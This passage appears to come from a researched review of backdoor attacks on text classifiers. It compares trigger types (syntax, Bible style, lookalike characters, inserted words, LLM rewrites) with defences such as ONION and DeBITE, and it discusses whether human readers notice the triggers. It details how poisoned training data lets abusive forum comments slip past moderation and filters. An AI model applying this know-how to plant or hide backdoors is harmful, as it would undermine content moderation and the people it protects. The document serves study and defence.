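| Syntax | Abusive posts | 99.2% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Syntax | News topics | 99.9% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Bible style | Film reviews | 94.7% | 88.6% | 91.7% |
| Bible style | Abusive posts | 90.7% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
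| Bible style | News topics | 97.6% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

Style had the lowest attack success rate of the three and reduced clean accuracy on film reviews the most, by about three points. The researchers expected the lower success rate because style is more abstract than an inserted word and so harder for a model to memorize. The same abstractness makes the trigger hard to remove.

The control experiment described earlier may contain a copying error in its syntax figures. Shen and colleagues give the same ASRs as *Hidden Killer* for film reviews and offensive posts, to two decimal places. For news they give 94.09%, which is *Hidden Killer*'s clean accuracy, while its ASR was 99.92%. With the latter figure, the difference between the poisoned and clean models on news would be about 94 points instead of 88.

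### Large language models take over the rewriting

STRAP needs a collection of texts in the chosen style and a model trained on them, while a large language model needs only a written instruction. LLMBkd, an attack by You et al., used two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and tried 14 styles, including a lawyer's, a sports commentator's and a plain rewrite with no style specified.

The instruction can also specify the sentiment of the result, which makes large language models convenient for clean-label attacks but weakens the link to the original text. A model asked for a negative review may keep the label but drop the specific criticism or make it harsher, as with "Total snooze". On the abuse datasets, the instructions for test texts also asked for toxicity. A high ASR there shows that toxic text in the trigger style gets past the classifier, but not that an attacker's own message survives the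 rewrite.

Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant because the classifier can learn the labels without using the trigger. If a polite comment in biblical English is labeled "not toxic", its content already explains the label. You et al. found that poisoned samples were more effective at planting the backdoor when an unpoisoned model had trouble classifying them. The table gives ASR on film reviews for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

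| Trigger | Without selection | Hard samples selected |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 19.2% | 86.1% |
| Syntax | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| Bible style, STRAP | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Bible style, large language model | 92.0% | 96.7% |

The older attacks, including the inserted word that scored 100% in 2021, are far less effective under these conditions. Their near-perfect results evidently depended heavily on false labels and large amounts of poisoned data. Gupta and colleagues got similarly low results for syntax and Bible style at the same poisoning rate, which makes Shen and colleagues' high figure for a clean model on Bible-style reviews look even less typical.

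LLMBkd's lead was largest on film reviews. With hard samples selected, the syntax trigger did as well on two other datasets, reaching 99.2% against LLMBkd's 99.0% on ToxiGen (a set of machine-generated toxic and harmless statements) and matching it at 99.9% on AG's News. The choice of style also mattered. On film reviews, the plain rewrite reached only 39.7% even with selection, and the large language model's tweet style reached 26.1% without selection. You et al. acknowledge that a distinctive style may work better as a trigger but also be easier to spot.

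They also reformatted GPT-3.5's rewrites to match the SST-2 film reviews, which are in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation. Otherwise, a classifier could have learned GPT-3.5's standard capitalization and spacing as the trigger. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before. Skipping this step matters less for the 2021 BERT results, because that version of BERT ignores capital letters.

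To check the labels, You and colleagues first hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers did barely better than chance, even on unaltered reviews. Five computer science graduate students then labelled 600 texts, and LLMBkd's rewrites had the lowest error rate of the rewriting attacks. The failed first attempt shows why human label checks should also include the original texts.

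### How later work treats these triggers

The triggers from 2021 have become standard test cases for defences. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses *Hidden Killer* with its original template and poisons 10% of the samples outside the target class. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) uses the same template and describes the Bible and poetry triggers as highly invisible, with an attack success rate above 90%. That figure comes from experiments with false labels and does not apply to a clean-label attacker with 1% of the data.

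Defenders also have better tools than ONION. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports detecting most triggered texts across several variants of *Hidden Killer*. You et al. weakened their own attack by retraining the classifier on correctly labelled texts in the attacker's style. But a defence that stops one well-known template may not stop a less familiar one, so tests on several variants are more informative.

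The later paper *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* argues that a defender can detect *Hidden Killer* by its rare sentence structures, and instead uses a generative model's own way of rewriting text as the trigger. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) agrees that rewriting by large language models is stealthier, but finds syntax and style less effective as triggers than individual words. It therefore returns to words and searches for the ones that make the most efficient triggers.

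## Abnormalities that programs can detect

A program can detect abnormal text only by comparing it with a reference, such as a table of characters, a dictionary, or a language model's estimate of which words usually follow which. Each comparison detects some triggers and misses others. A comment with one letter from the wrong alphabet fails a character check, even though it reads normally. A proverb added to a film review passes both the character check and the dictionary check because its letters and words are all ordinary.

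### Characters that only look right

Unicode, the standard computers use to represent text, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin small "e" and a Cyrillic letter that looks just like it have different code points, so a program treats them as different letters. Li and colleagues used such lookalikes, called homographs, as a trigger. They replaced a few characters in toxic comments with homographs and labelled the results "not toxic".

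The classifier can detect the change because of its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into words or pieces of words from a fixed list before the model processes it. BERT's tokenizer normally breaks a rare word into smaller pieces that are on its list. If a foreign character prevents that, it replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token. The comment looks unchanged on the screen, but the model receives the unknown token and learns to associate it with the target label. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for their invisible characters and random misspellings. The explanation does not apply to GPT-2, whose tokenizer works from bytes and has no unknown token, so a lookalike letter would appear as an unusual sequence of pieces.

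Li and colleagues tested the trigger on a BERT classifier, with 3% of the training data poisoned. Replacing one character at the front of a comment gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 83.7%, while replacing one in the middle gave only 68.6%. Three characters at the front gave 98.7%, and four gave 99.5%. The model still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before. The "at least 97%" in the paper's abstract therefore describes the better settings. With three characters at the front, poisoning 87 comments (0.3% of the training set) was enough for an ASR of 97.9%.

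These results date from 2021, and the defence is simple, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Besides running a spell checker, a system can normalise its input by converting variant characters to a standard form. Unicode's compatibility normalisation turns the bold, Fraktur and monospace mathematical letters in one of Li and colleagues' examples into plain ones. It does not change the Cyrillic letter, because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. For such cases, the Unicode Consortium publishes a table of confusable characters and the letters they resemble. Li and colleagues took their lookalikes from this table, and a defender can use it to convert them back.

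Normalisation has drawbacks. Li and colleagues point out that filtering out lookalike characters takes time and can delete symbols that belong in a mathematical formula. A forum with Russian members cannot convert every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one, although it could flag words that mix the two alphabets. Invisible characters are easier to strip, but some are needed for Persian spelling and certain emoji.

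On the forum, normalising an incoming comment restores the original abuse and removes the trigger, so the trigger can no longer make the classifier let the comment through. Normalising the training data helps less, because it removes the lookalike characters from the 3,000 poisoned comments but leaves their false labels. The classifier then learns from these comments as ordinary labelling mistakes.

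### Words and sentences that do not fit

A dictionary check cannot detect a changed letter that produces another real word. One of Chen and colleagues' misspellings changes "ideas" to "ideal" at the end of a film review. A program can detect this only by checking whether the word suits its context, and most inserted triggers require the same check.

The simplest inserted trigger is one fixed word. According to Chen and colleagues, common words are harder to detect than rare ones but make worse triggers because of false triggering. In *ONION*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared the two on film reviews. With an LSTM, rare words reached an attack success rate of 94.1%, against 58.3% for common words. With BERT, common words reached 93.3%.

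An attacker can also place the trigger word where it fits the text. Chen and colleagues inserted it at the position where a language model assigned the resulting text the highest probability. Rare words still reached a 99.6% attack success rate, but the rate for common words was about eight percentage points lower than with a fixed position.

A fixed trigger sentence, such as "practice makes perfect" at the end of a review, contains no odd words. Only the sentence as a whole is out of place, so a program has to check whether it fits the surrounding text.

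### Perplexity

Programs usually make that judgement with perplexity. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. For a text of *m* words,

$$\text{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_m)=P(w_1,\dots,w_m)^{-1/m}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/m}$$

The exponent averages over the words, so a text does not count as improbable merely because it is long. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

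Suppose a text has three words with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. If someone inserts a nonsense word with a probability of 0.00001 and the other probabilities stay the same, the product drops to 10⁻⁸ and the perplexity rises to 100.

The same word has much less effect on the perplexity of a longer text. Thirty words with a perplexity of 10 have a joint probability of 10⁻³⁰. Adding the nonsense word lowers this to 10⁻³⁵, which gives a perplexity of about 13.5 over 31 words. A filter that rejects whole comments above some perplexity would therefore miss a strange word in a long comment, and it would reject short, harmless comments full of slang.

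### How ONION finds the odd word

ONION scores individual words instead of the whole text, and it needs no training data because it checks each text before it reaches the classifier.

1. GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the full text, *p*₀.
2. ONION removes the first word, computes the perplexity of what remains, and puts the word back. It does the same for every other word, which gives *p*ᵢ for word *i*.
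3. Each word gets a suspicion score, *f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ. A high score means that the text became much more probable without the word.
4. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

The sentence "The film has a blick lovely score", where "blick" is the inserted trigger, might have a perplexity of 310 (an invented figure).

| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
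|---|---|---|
| The | 335 | −25 |
| film | 390 | −80 |
| has | 365 | −55 |
| a | 322 | −12 |
| blick | 62 | 248 |
| lovely | 298 | 12 |
| score | 340 | −30 |

A threshold of 50 removes only "blick", so the classifier receives the original sentence. A threshold of 0 also removes "lovely", which expresses the reviewer's opinion, and a threshold of −20 would remove "a" as well. Lowering the threshold catches more triggers but damages more ordinary text.

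Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on clean validation texts, or at 0 if they had no such texts. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a threshold of 0, while *MSDT* (2022) gives ONION's range as −100 to 0. Two results reported for ONION may therefore come from filters that differ greatly in strictness.

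### What it catches

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on BERT before and after ONION, which was calculated from Qi and colleagues' figures. Each film review had one trigger word, each offensive post had three and each news item had five. The fixed sentence appeared once per text.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 40.3% | 100% → 52.7% | 100% → 52.3% |
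| Medium-frequency words | 100% → 32.9% | 100% → 22.5% | 100% → 13.5% |
| Common words | 93.3% → 38.6% | 98.9% → 23.3% | 100% → 13.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 75.6% | 100% → 58.7% | 100% → 36.6% |

ONION also caught common words used as triggers, because it tests whether a word fits its context, and a frequent word can still be out of place. More surprisingly, rare words survived better than common ones in the posts and news items. This may be because a rare word is such a strong signal that one is enough to activate the backdoor. ONION removed the rare trigger from 76% of film reviews. If it removed each of three rare words in a post independently at that rate, at least one would remain in 57% of posts, close to the 52.7% in the table.

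The ONION filter missed the trigger in 222 of 912 triggered film reviews, and the attack succeeded on all 222. It deleted the trigger from the other 690, but the model still gave 18.1% of them, or about 125, the attacker's label. The backdoor did not cause these results, because the trigger was gone. Some were probably ordinary errors, and others were probably caused by the filter's damage to the text. The model gave the attacker's label to 14.9% of reviews where ONION had deleted only the trigger and 33.3% where it had also deleted four or more normal words, though only 42 reviews were in the second group.

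ONION also deleted at least one word from 28.8% of clean reviews, and most of the deleted words were rare. In one harmless review, "soccer" scored 86.90, while a nonsense trigger in another review scored 86.88, so any threshold that deleted the trigger would also have deleted "soccer".

Qi and colleagues report that the filter lowers clean accuracy by an average of only 0.99 points, but their breakdown for film reviews suggests a larger loss. BERT correctly classified 90.3% of the reviews the filter left unchanged, but only about 82% of those from which it removed words. Reviews with rare words may be harder to classify, so the filter may not have caused the whole gap. However, the groups in the breakdown average 87.8%, while the paper gives 89.95% for all reviews together. These figures cannot both be right, and the lower one would mean a loss of about three points for this model instead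 of one.

### What it misses

On film reviews, ONION is less effective against the fixed sentence than against the rare word because the sentence's words make one another more probable. Removing "practice" from "practice makes perfect" makes the remaining text less probable, so the word gets a negative score and is kept. Deleting the whole proverb might well lower the perplexity, but ONION tests only one word at a time. Setting the threshold to 0 cut the rare word's attack success rate to 15.6%, but the sentence's rate was still 75.6%.

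Testing groups of words could fix this, but the number of groups grows quickly with the length of the text. A 20-word text has 210 unbroken stretches of one or more words, and each would need its own perplexity calculation. Qi and colleagues tried two optimisation methods that search for the best combination of words to delete, but both took longer than ONION and worked no better.

*Hidden Killer* showed that triggers made by rewriting a sentence leave no single word to delete. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION has difficulty with these triggers and with inserted sentences that suit their context. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), which attacks models that generate text, found that ONION missed far more triggered sentences than it caught when the attack preserved sentence structure.

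Recent tests on classifiers show the same split between attacks. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attack success rate after ONION on AG's News ranged from 25.75% to 49.63% for one attack, depending on the model. For two other attacks, it was at least 98.25%.

### Sentences written by a language model

The trigger in Li and colleagues' second attack is a sentence that a language model generates to follow the beginning of a comment.

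Li and colleagues used two generators. The older one, an LSTM trained on similar comments, reached an attack success rate of 99.4% with only 1% of the training data poisoned. The newer one, PPLM, which steers GPT-2 towards a chosen topic, needed 3% poisoned data and sentences of up to 40 tokens to reach 97%. The researchers suspected that clumsier text makes a stronger signal. The LSTM did best on toxic comments with its simplest way of choosing words, which they expected to produce the least fluent sentences. In question answering, too, the more natural PPLM sentences were slightly less effective.

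Average perplexity would not have exposed the PPLM sentences, which scored lower than both the LSTM sentences and the human-written text in the datasets. Their scores were low partly because a GPT model computed them and PPLM is built on GPT-2. A model is likely to assign low perplexity to text from a closely related model.

Sentences with low perplexity can still read unnaturally. Some LSTM sentences repeated one clause over and over, which made them predictable but plainly odd. Li and colleagues found that such sentences had low perplexity on average but might still reveal the backdoor. A filter that flags only high perplexity would miss them, so it helps to check for repeated phrases too. That check would not reliably separate generated sentences from original ones, because the generated sentences as a whole repeated phrases less than the original toxic comments did. Length did not distinguish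 them either, averaging 20.9 words for LSTM sentences, 17.3 for PPLM sentences and 18.9 for the original comments.

To test whether the backdoor depended on subject matter, Li and colleagues trained it on PPLM sentences about topics such as law, religion and space, then tested it on sentences about the military and monsters. The attack still worked, so the classifier had apparently learned a general trace of the generator. In principle, a defender could train a detector on the same trace. The defender would need samples from the right generator, and the detector would also flag harmless comments that people had written with a similar tool.

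### The price of a lower threshold

The clearest recent figures on ONION's threshold come from *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, August 2026), a study that planted backdoors in models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Each of the four triggers is a short, fluent phrase placed before the instruction, and each causes a different failure, such as closing the gripper too early.

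Liu and colleagues chose the trigger phrases for low perplexity, the same quantity that ONION measures. In one group of tasks, the average perplexity was 22.1 for clean instructions and between 23.7 and 28.1 for triggered ones. In two of the four groups, one phrase made the instructions slightly more probable.

ONION was run on 37 clean and 148 triggered instructions at thresholds from −5 to 5. A trigger counted as detected if ONION deleted at least one of its tokens.

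| Threshold | Triggers detected | Clean instructions altered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 73.0% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| −1 | 16.2% | 86.5% |
| −3 | 43.9% | 94.6% |
| −5 | 56.8% | 94.6% |

At its most aggressive setting, ONION removed a token from 56.8% of the triggers and altered almost every clean instruction. The rate varied widely among the four trigger phrases. Two of them each lost a token in 36 of 37 instructions, and the third lost one in 12. The fourth never lost a token, so an attacker who knew this would use that phrase.

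Even calling these cases "detected" overstates what a defender would gain. Liu and colleagues could count them because they knew which words were the trigger. A defender sees only that the filter deleted a few words, which it also does to nearly all clean instructions. ONION also never removed a whole trigger at any threshold, and the remaining words might still trigger the backdoor. In a separate test, replacing one word of each phrase with a synonym lowered the attack's success by less than two points on average. This only hints that a partly deleted trigger would still work, because deleting a word is a different change from replacing it.

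GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, did no better as a detector. Liu and colleagues showed it each instruction on its own and asked whether someone had maliciously modified it. It answered "clean" for all 185, including those with triggers. The trigger phrases are ordinary English and may contain nothing detectable without other instructions for comparison.

The low detection rate probably carries over to a forum's classifier, since ONION also left *Hidden Killer*'s rewritten reviews almost as effective as before. The damage to clean text is less certain to carry over. The robot instructions are short commands from only 37 tasks, and Liu and colleagues counted how many the filter altered without measuring whether the robot then did worse. A robot told to put the bowl on the plate needs both nouns, but a classifier can often give the right label with a word missing. Qi and colleagues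 reported that lowering the threshold hardly changed clean accuracy on film reviews. The forum would have to measure the damage on its own comments, particularly the short ones, where deleting "not" or a single insult could change the correct label.

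## Whether human readers notice the trigger

A trigger that passes every character, dictionary and perplexity check may still look wrong to a person. For example, a reader can see that "If it's routine, it's not there" is a strange film review. People also work at both points where someone might discover a backdoor. Companies such as Scale AI and Appen supply human labels and data cleaning for training sets, and moderators review comments that users or filters have flagged. These workers can notice an odd tone, missing content or a label that contradicts the text, even without instructions to look for them.

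Many researchers nevertheless infer what people would notice from automatic scores. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* reports an average perplexity of 41.73, about 110 lower than for a syntax trigger, and about four fewer grammar errors as evidence that people would struggle to detect its trigger. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* uses the same two measures to judge what "human cognition" would perceive. Li and colleagues designed their triggers to fool human inspectors, but their evidence is mainly the visual similarity of the lookalike letters and automatic measurements of the generated sentences.

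*AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses GPT-4 instead of human readers to rate how well an instruction hides a trigger, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating considers odd words, fluency, relevance and placement. Such ratings still need to be checked against human ratings.

### The annotation study

In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, Wencong You and Daniel Lowd of the University of Oregon paid seven students $18 an hour to judge film reviews from SST-2. The students were all adult native English speakers who had no other part in the project. The altered reviews came from ten clean-label attacks, tested with 5% poisoned data. The students judged four aspects of each attack in three tasks.

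1. *Label consistency.* The students marked 220 reviews as positive, negative or unclear. Twenty came from each attack and 20 were unaltered. The majority's answer counted.
2. *Meaning, and grammar and style.* The students saw 20 original reviews, each with ten altered versions. They rated every version from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the original, once for meaning and once for grammar and style.
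3. *Invisibility.* The students went through 400 reviews, half of them poisoned, and picked out those that stood out as likely to be poisoned. Each page mixed ten clean reviews with one from each attack.

The third task gives the attack invisibility rate (AIR):

$$\text{AIR}=\frac{\text{poisoned samples of an attack that readers missed}}{\text{all poisoned samples of that attack}}$$

You and Lowd mainly report AIR over individual votes. Seven students each judged 20 reviews per attack, which makes 140 judgements. If they missed the poisoned review in 31 of these, the AIR is 0.221.

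A reader who flags nothing would give every attack a perfect AIR of 1. You and Lowd therefore compare AIR with the share of clean reviews that the students did not flag. The closer the two figures are, the less the poisoned reviews stand out.

### One attribute instead of a whole style

Five of the ten attacks already existed. The other five used You and Lowd's own method, AttrBkd, in which a large language model rewrites reviews to show a single stylistic attribute.

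A register, or broad style, combines many attributes. Biblical English has archaic words, a formal tone, inverted word order and repetition. It also has words that readers recognise at once, such as "behold", just as tweets have hashtags. AttrBkd uses only one attribute, such as old-fashioned diction. To find candidates, You and Lowd had a language model describe the style of texts from an existing attack, then chose one of the most common descriptions.

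In the full tweet style, the review "routine, harmless diversion and little else" became "Just another day, another distraction.#RoutineLife #SameOldStory". With only the single attribute, informal language with internet slang, it became "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it." The second version is chattier than the original, but a person could easily have written it about a film. It has no hashtags to catch a reader's eye, and plenty of ordinary reviews are informal. The classifier can still learn the attribute because it appears throughout the poisoned samples, which all have the same label.

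The inserted-sentence attack used the trigger "I watch this 3D movie". The attribute derived from it, an emphasis on the film's 3D visuals, changes what the review is about rather than its style.

### What the students noticed

The table shows the five existing attacks and the single attributes drawn from the two broad styles. "Plain rewrite" means the language model paraphrased the review without a prescribed style. ParaScore automatically measures paraphrase quality.

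| Trigger | Label consistency | Meaning (1 to 5) | Grammar and style (1 to 5) | AIR | ParaScore | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 69.2% | 3.27 | 2.84 | 0.221 | 0.939 | 95.7% |
| Syntax | 17.7% | 2.10 | 2.69 | 0.379 | 0.911 | 80.6% |
| Bible style | 86.7% | 3.69 | 2.19 | 0.364 | 0.883 | 99.6% |
| One attribute of Bible style | 93.3% | 3.87 | 2.47 | 0.450 | 0.896 | 99.7% |
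| Tweet style | 100% | 3.83 | 2.81 | 0.543 | 0.884 | 88.2% |
| One attribute of tweet style | 100% | 3.84 | 2.92 | 0.643 | 0.906 | 97.3% |
| Plain rewrite | 100% | 3.91 | 3.70 | 0.936 | 0.913 | 10.9% |

The students flagged the inserted sentence in 78% of their judgements, compared with 36% for the tweet attribute. They rarely noticed the plain rewrite, but it hardly worked as a backdoor. The single attribute drawn from the syntax attack, short and choppy sentences, had the same AIR as the tweet attribute and an even higher attack success rate of 99.8%.

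The paper reports conflicting ASRs for the full tweet style, 88.2% in its opening comparison (as in the table) and 95.9% in its full results. The single attribute's lead in ASR is about nine points with the first figure and 1.4 points with the second. The AIR is 0.543 in both places.

You and Lowd report that AttrBkd raised AIR by an average of 15.6 points across the five pairs of attacks. Most of that gain comes from replacing the inserted sentence and the syntax trigger, which are different kinds of trigger. The Bible and tweet pairs more fairly test a single attribute against a whole register, and their gains were 8.6 and 10 points. The 10-point gap amounts to 14 of 140 judgements, so it would disappear if each of the seven students had overlooked two more of the 20 tweet-style reviews.

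AIR does not measure whether the poisoned reviews still match their labels. The students agreed with the intended label for only 17.7% of the syntax attack's reviews, far below the 62% that Yan, Gupta and Ren found for the same kind of trigger in *BITE*. You and Lowd selected the poisoned samples that an unpoisoned model was most likely to get wrong, which favours rewrites that have turned a favourable review into an unfavourable one. This may explain part of the difference. An attack that uses such mislabelled rewrites is no longer clean-label, and You and Lowd suspect that wrong labels contributed to its success.

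A data reviewer who sees the labels would probably catch more of these samples than readers did in the invisibility task (AIR 0.379), where they judged only which texts stood out. Label consistency was 92.9% for the unaltered reviews, lower than for most of the language model's rewrites. The model had instructions to express a particular sentiment, so its reviews may have been clearer than the originals.

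### Why automatic scores and readers disagree

The inserted sentence has the best ParaScore in the table and the worst AIR. In the example review, the attack produced "routine, harmless diversion and I watch this 3D movie little else." This keeps every original word in order, so a program that compares the two versions finds them very similar, but a reader sees the original sentence break off in the middle.

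Cosine similarity to the originals also favoured the inserted sentence, at 0.818 against 0.639 for the tweet attribute. Perplexity, by contrast, ranked the inserted sentence last, which matches the students' judgements. All ten attacks lowered perplexity, which would normally suggest more natural text, but the inserted sentence lowered it least, by 123 points. The tweet attribute ranked second to last, although the students missed it almost three times as often as the inserted sentence. It is odd that the inserted sentence lowered perplexity at all. SST-2 reviews are often short fragments to which a language model assigns low probability, so adding five common words may lower the average perplexity even when they interrupt the sentence.

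Similarity to the original is also the wrong measure of whether readers notice a trigger, because a person who checks training data sees only the poisoned review and compares it with the other reviews on the page. A rewrite can differ greatly from its source and still look ordinary. The students' ratings show the same problem. They gave the inserted sentence 2.84 for grammar and style and the tweet attribute 2.92, but they flagged the inserted sentence more than twice as often in the invisibility task. They could see the original only in the rating task.

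Based on the published averages, the correlation between ParaScore and AIR across all ten attacks is about −0.1. It rises to about 0.5 when the attack that inserts a sentence is excluded. Nine attacks are too few for a firm estimate, but ParaScore may be somewhat useful for comparing rewrites with each other. It is most misleading when a study compares rewrites with insertions, as many papers do to show that their own trigger is stealthier.

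### Earlier tests with readers

Earlier studies had also used human readers, usually to answer one narrower question. In *Kallima*, five annotators labelled 60 shuffled texts for each trigger, which tests whether the labels fit but not whether anyone would notice the trigger. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, three annotators checked the labels of 300 poisoned texts, then sorted 40 poisoned and 160 clean texts into human-written and machine-generated. *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (2023), which uses punctuation marks as triggers, repeats this sorting test with 40 poisoned and 160 clean news items. In both sorting tests, the annotators had the most trouble with the paper's own attack.

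Yan and colleagues ran a similar test for *BITE*, with 50 poisoned and 150 clean film reviews for each attack. Five crowd workers labeled the reviews as human-written or machine-edited, and the majority label was used for each review. The score was macro F1, which balances missed reviews against false alarms for each of the two categories and averages the results. A lower score means the trigger was better hidden. Bible style scored 0.57, their own word-changing attack 0.61 and syntax 0.71. Someone who called every review human-written would score 0.43, so Bible style was not far from undetectable.

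In You and Lowd's study, however, readers noticed Bible style about as often as syntax. The rewriting tools probably account for much of the difference. The style-transfer model that Yan and colleagues used turned one review into "John Leguizamo may be a dramatic actor, but not in this movie", which does not sound biblical. Llama 3, which You and Lowd used, produced rewrites that began "for behold" and "and it came to pass". The Llama 3 version was easier for people to spot and worked far better as a trigger, with an ASR of 99.6% against 17.0%, although You and Lowd also poisoned five times as much of the data and selected the samples.

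The question put to human readers also matters. Asking whether a machine wrote a text is a reasonable test for clumsy rewrites, but a fluent text can seem machine-written without seeming malicious, as when a forum member polishes a comment with a chatbot. Asking which texts stand out is closer to what a data reviewer does.

### From the study to everyday review

Some conditions in You and Lowd's study made detection easier than it would be in practice. The students knew that some of the reviews had been tampered with. They had already studied altered versions in two earlier tasks, and they practised on examples with explanations before they began. Half of the reviews they searched were poisoned, ten times the share in the training data.

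Other conditions may have made detection harder. Every page included one review from each attack, so a subtle rewrite may have looked normal beside a biblical one and a broken one. The task was estimated to take an hour and a half, or about 13 seconds per review. The students' attention evidently lapsed, because they missed the phrase "I watch this 3D movie" in 22% of their judgements even though it appeared on every page. Part of any AIR therefore reflects tired readers rather than how well the trigger is hidden.

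The results also come from short texts, since SST-2 reviews average about 19 words. A longer comment gives readers more chance to notice an unusual style, but it also makes a single inserted sentence easier to miss. The readers saw only texts written by Llama 3, with attributes derived from existing attacks. You and Lowd describe two other ways of finding attributes but did not test them on readers. They also consider the output of the GPT models and Mixtral subtler than Llama 3's.

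On the forum, a reviewer who reads 200 random training comments sees about six poisoned ones. If the AIRs carried over, she would flag about five of the six if the trigger were the inserted sentence, and the repeated phrase would reveal the attack. She would flag about two if the trigger were the tweet attribute. If she also flagged ordinary comments as rarely as the students flagged plain rewrites, those two would be mixed in with a dozen false alarms and would share no phrase that connected them.

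Reading every training text might not stop the attack either. At 5% poisoning, SST-2 contains about 346 poisoned reviews. A reader who removed 36% of them would leave more than 220, or about 3% of the training set. You and Lowd found that attributes written by Llama 3 often exceeded 90% ASR with 1% of the data poisoned. But the reader might remove the samples with the strongest style, which could weaken the backdoor more than removing the same number at random.

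None of these studies observed moderators at work. A moderator may never see a triggered comment, because the forum's classifier has passed it as harmless. If a user reports the comment, the moderator has to decide whether it is abusive, which hardly depends on its tone. The moderator would probably delete it and treat it as an ordinary classifier error. To suspect a backdoor, someone would have to compare many such errors and notice what their wording has in common.

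## Content filters and defences against backdoors

Evading a content filter can mean either activating the backdoor in the classifier that serves as the filter or getting past separate programs, such as a word list or another supplier's classifier, on which the trigger has no special effect. Attack success rate (ASR) measures only the first. An attack can therefore have an ASR of 99% on a forum where other filters block nearly all of its comments.

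### What each layer of moderation can detect

A forum might screen comments in five steps.

| Layer | What it examines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Characters | Anything written in ordinary letters |
| Word list | Single words and phrases | Abuse that contains no listed word |
| Main classifier | The whole text | Any abuse that carries the trigger, if this model has the backdoor |
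| Second classifier | The whole text | Abuse it would miss without a trigger, and triggered abuse too if it learned from the same poisoned data |
| Human review | Meaning and context | Comments that no other layer and no user has flagged |

Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 abusive comments with the trigger. The word list blocks 300 of them, and the backdoored classifier passes 95% of the other 700, which leaves 665. A second classifier that has no backdoor and misses 10% of abuse would let through about 67 of those. If the forum trained both classifiers on the same poisoned comments and the second also passed 95%, about 632 would get through. A second classifier adds much less protection if it shares the first one's poisoned training data.

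The figure of 67 also assumes that the trigger doesn't confuse a clean model, but marked writing styles often did in the control experiment by Shen and colleagues.

Content filters screen for abuse, while backdoor defences check for signs of tampering in the training data, in the model's responses to altered text, or in the explanations it produces for its decisions.

### Words tied too closely to one label

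Together with their attack, Gupta and colleagues published DeBITE, a defence that counts how often each training word occurs under each label. For each word *w* and each label, it computes a z-score:

$$z(w)=\frac{\hat p(\text{label}\mid w)-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f[w]}}$$

Here *f*[*w*] is the number of training texts that contain the word, *p̂* is the share of those texts with the label, and *p*₀ is the label's share of the whole training set. The score measures how far *p̂* is from *p*₀, relative to the difference expected by chance. DeBITE takes each word's highest score over all labels, deletes every word that scores above 3 from the training texts, and trains the classifier on the remaining text.

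Suppose 80,000 of the forum's 100,000 training comments are labelled "not toxic", so *p*₀ is 0.8. A trigger word that occurs in 3,000 comments, all labelled "not toxic", scores 27.4. The word "lamp" occurs in 200 comments, 165 of them labelled "not toxic", so it scores only 0.9 and DeBITE keeps it. But "thanks" occurs in 1,000 comments, 950 of them labelled "not toxic", so it scores 11.9 and DeBITE deletes it along with the trigger. DeBITE also deletes common insults, which score highly for "toxic".

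This lowered the classifier's clean accuracy on film reviews by only about one point. BERT's earlier training probably taught it what "awful" means, so it needs few examples of the word.

Gupta and colleagues compared DeBITE with other defences against three clean-label attacks on film reviews, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the ASR after each defence. STRIP and RAP, described in the next part, test how a model reacts to altered text.

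| Defence | Bible style | Syntax | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% |
| ONION | 35.8% | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| STRIP | 30.7% | 52.4% | 62.9% |
| RAP | 26.7% | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| DeBITE | 27.9% | 33.9% | 56.7% |

DeBITE helped most against the syntax trigger, even though that trigger is a fixed sentence pattern rather than a word. The pattern repeats small words such as "when" or "if", which then appear unusually often under the target label. The result may be better than it looks, because if a clean model would misclassify about 25% of these reviews anyway, as in Shen and colleagues' control, DeBITE removed about two-thirds of the errors the backdoor added.

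DeBITE did worst against BITE, the attack it was made for. BITE spreads its signal over many words, and enough of that signal evidently survives when the strongest words are removed. None of the three attacks was designed to escape DeBITE, so the figures don't show how it would perform against an attacker who expects a defence based on word counts.

### Altering a text to see whether the prediction changes

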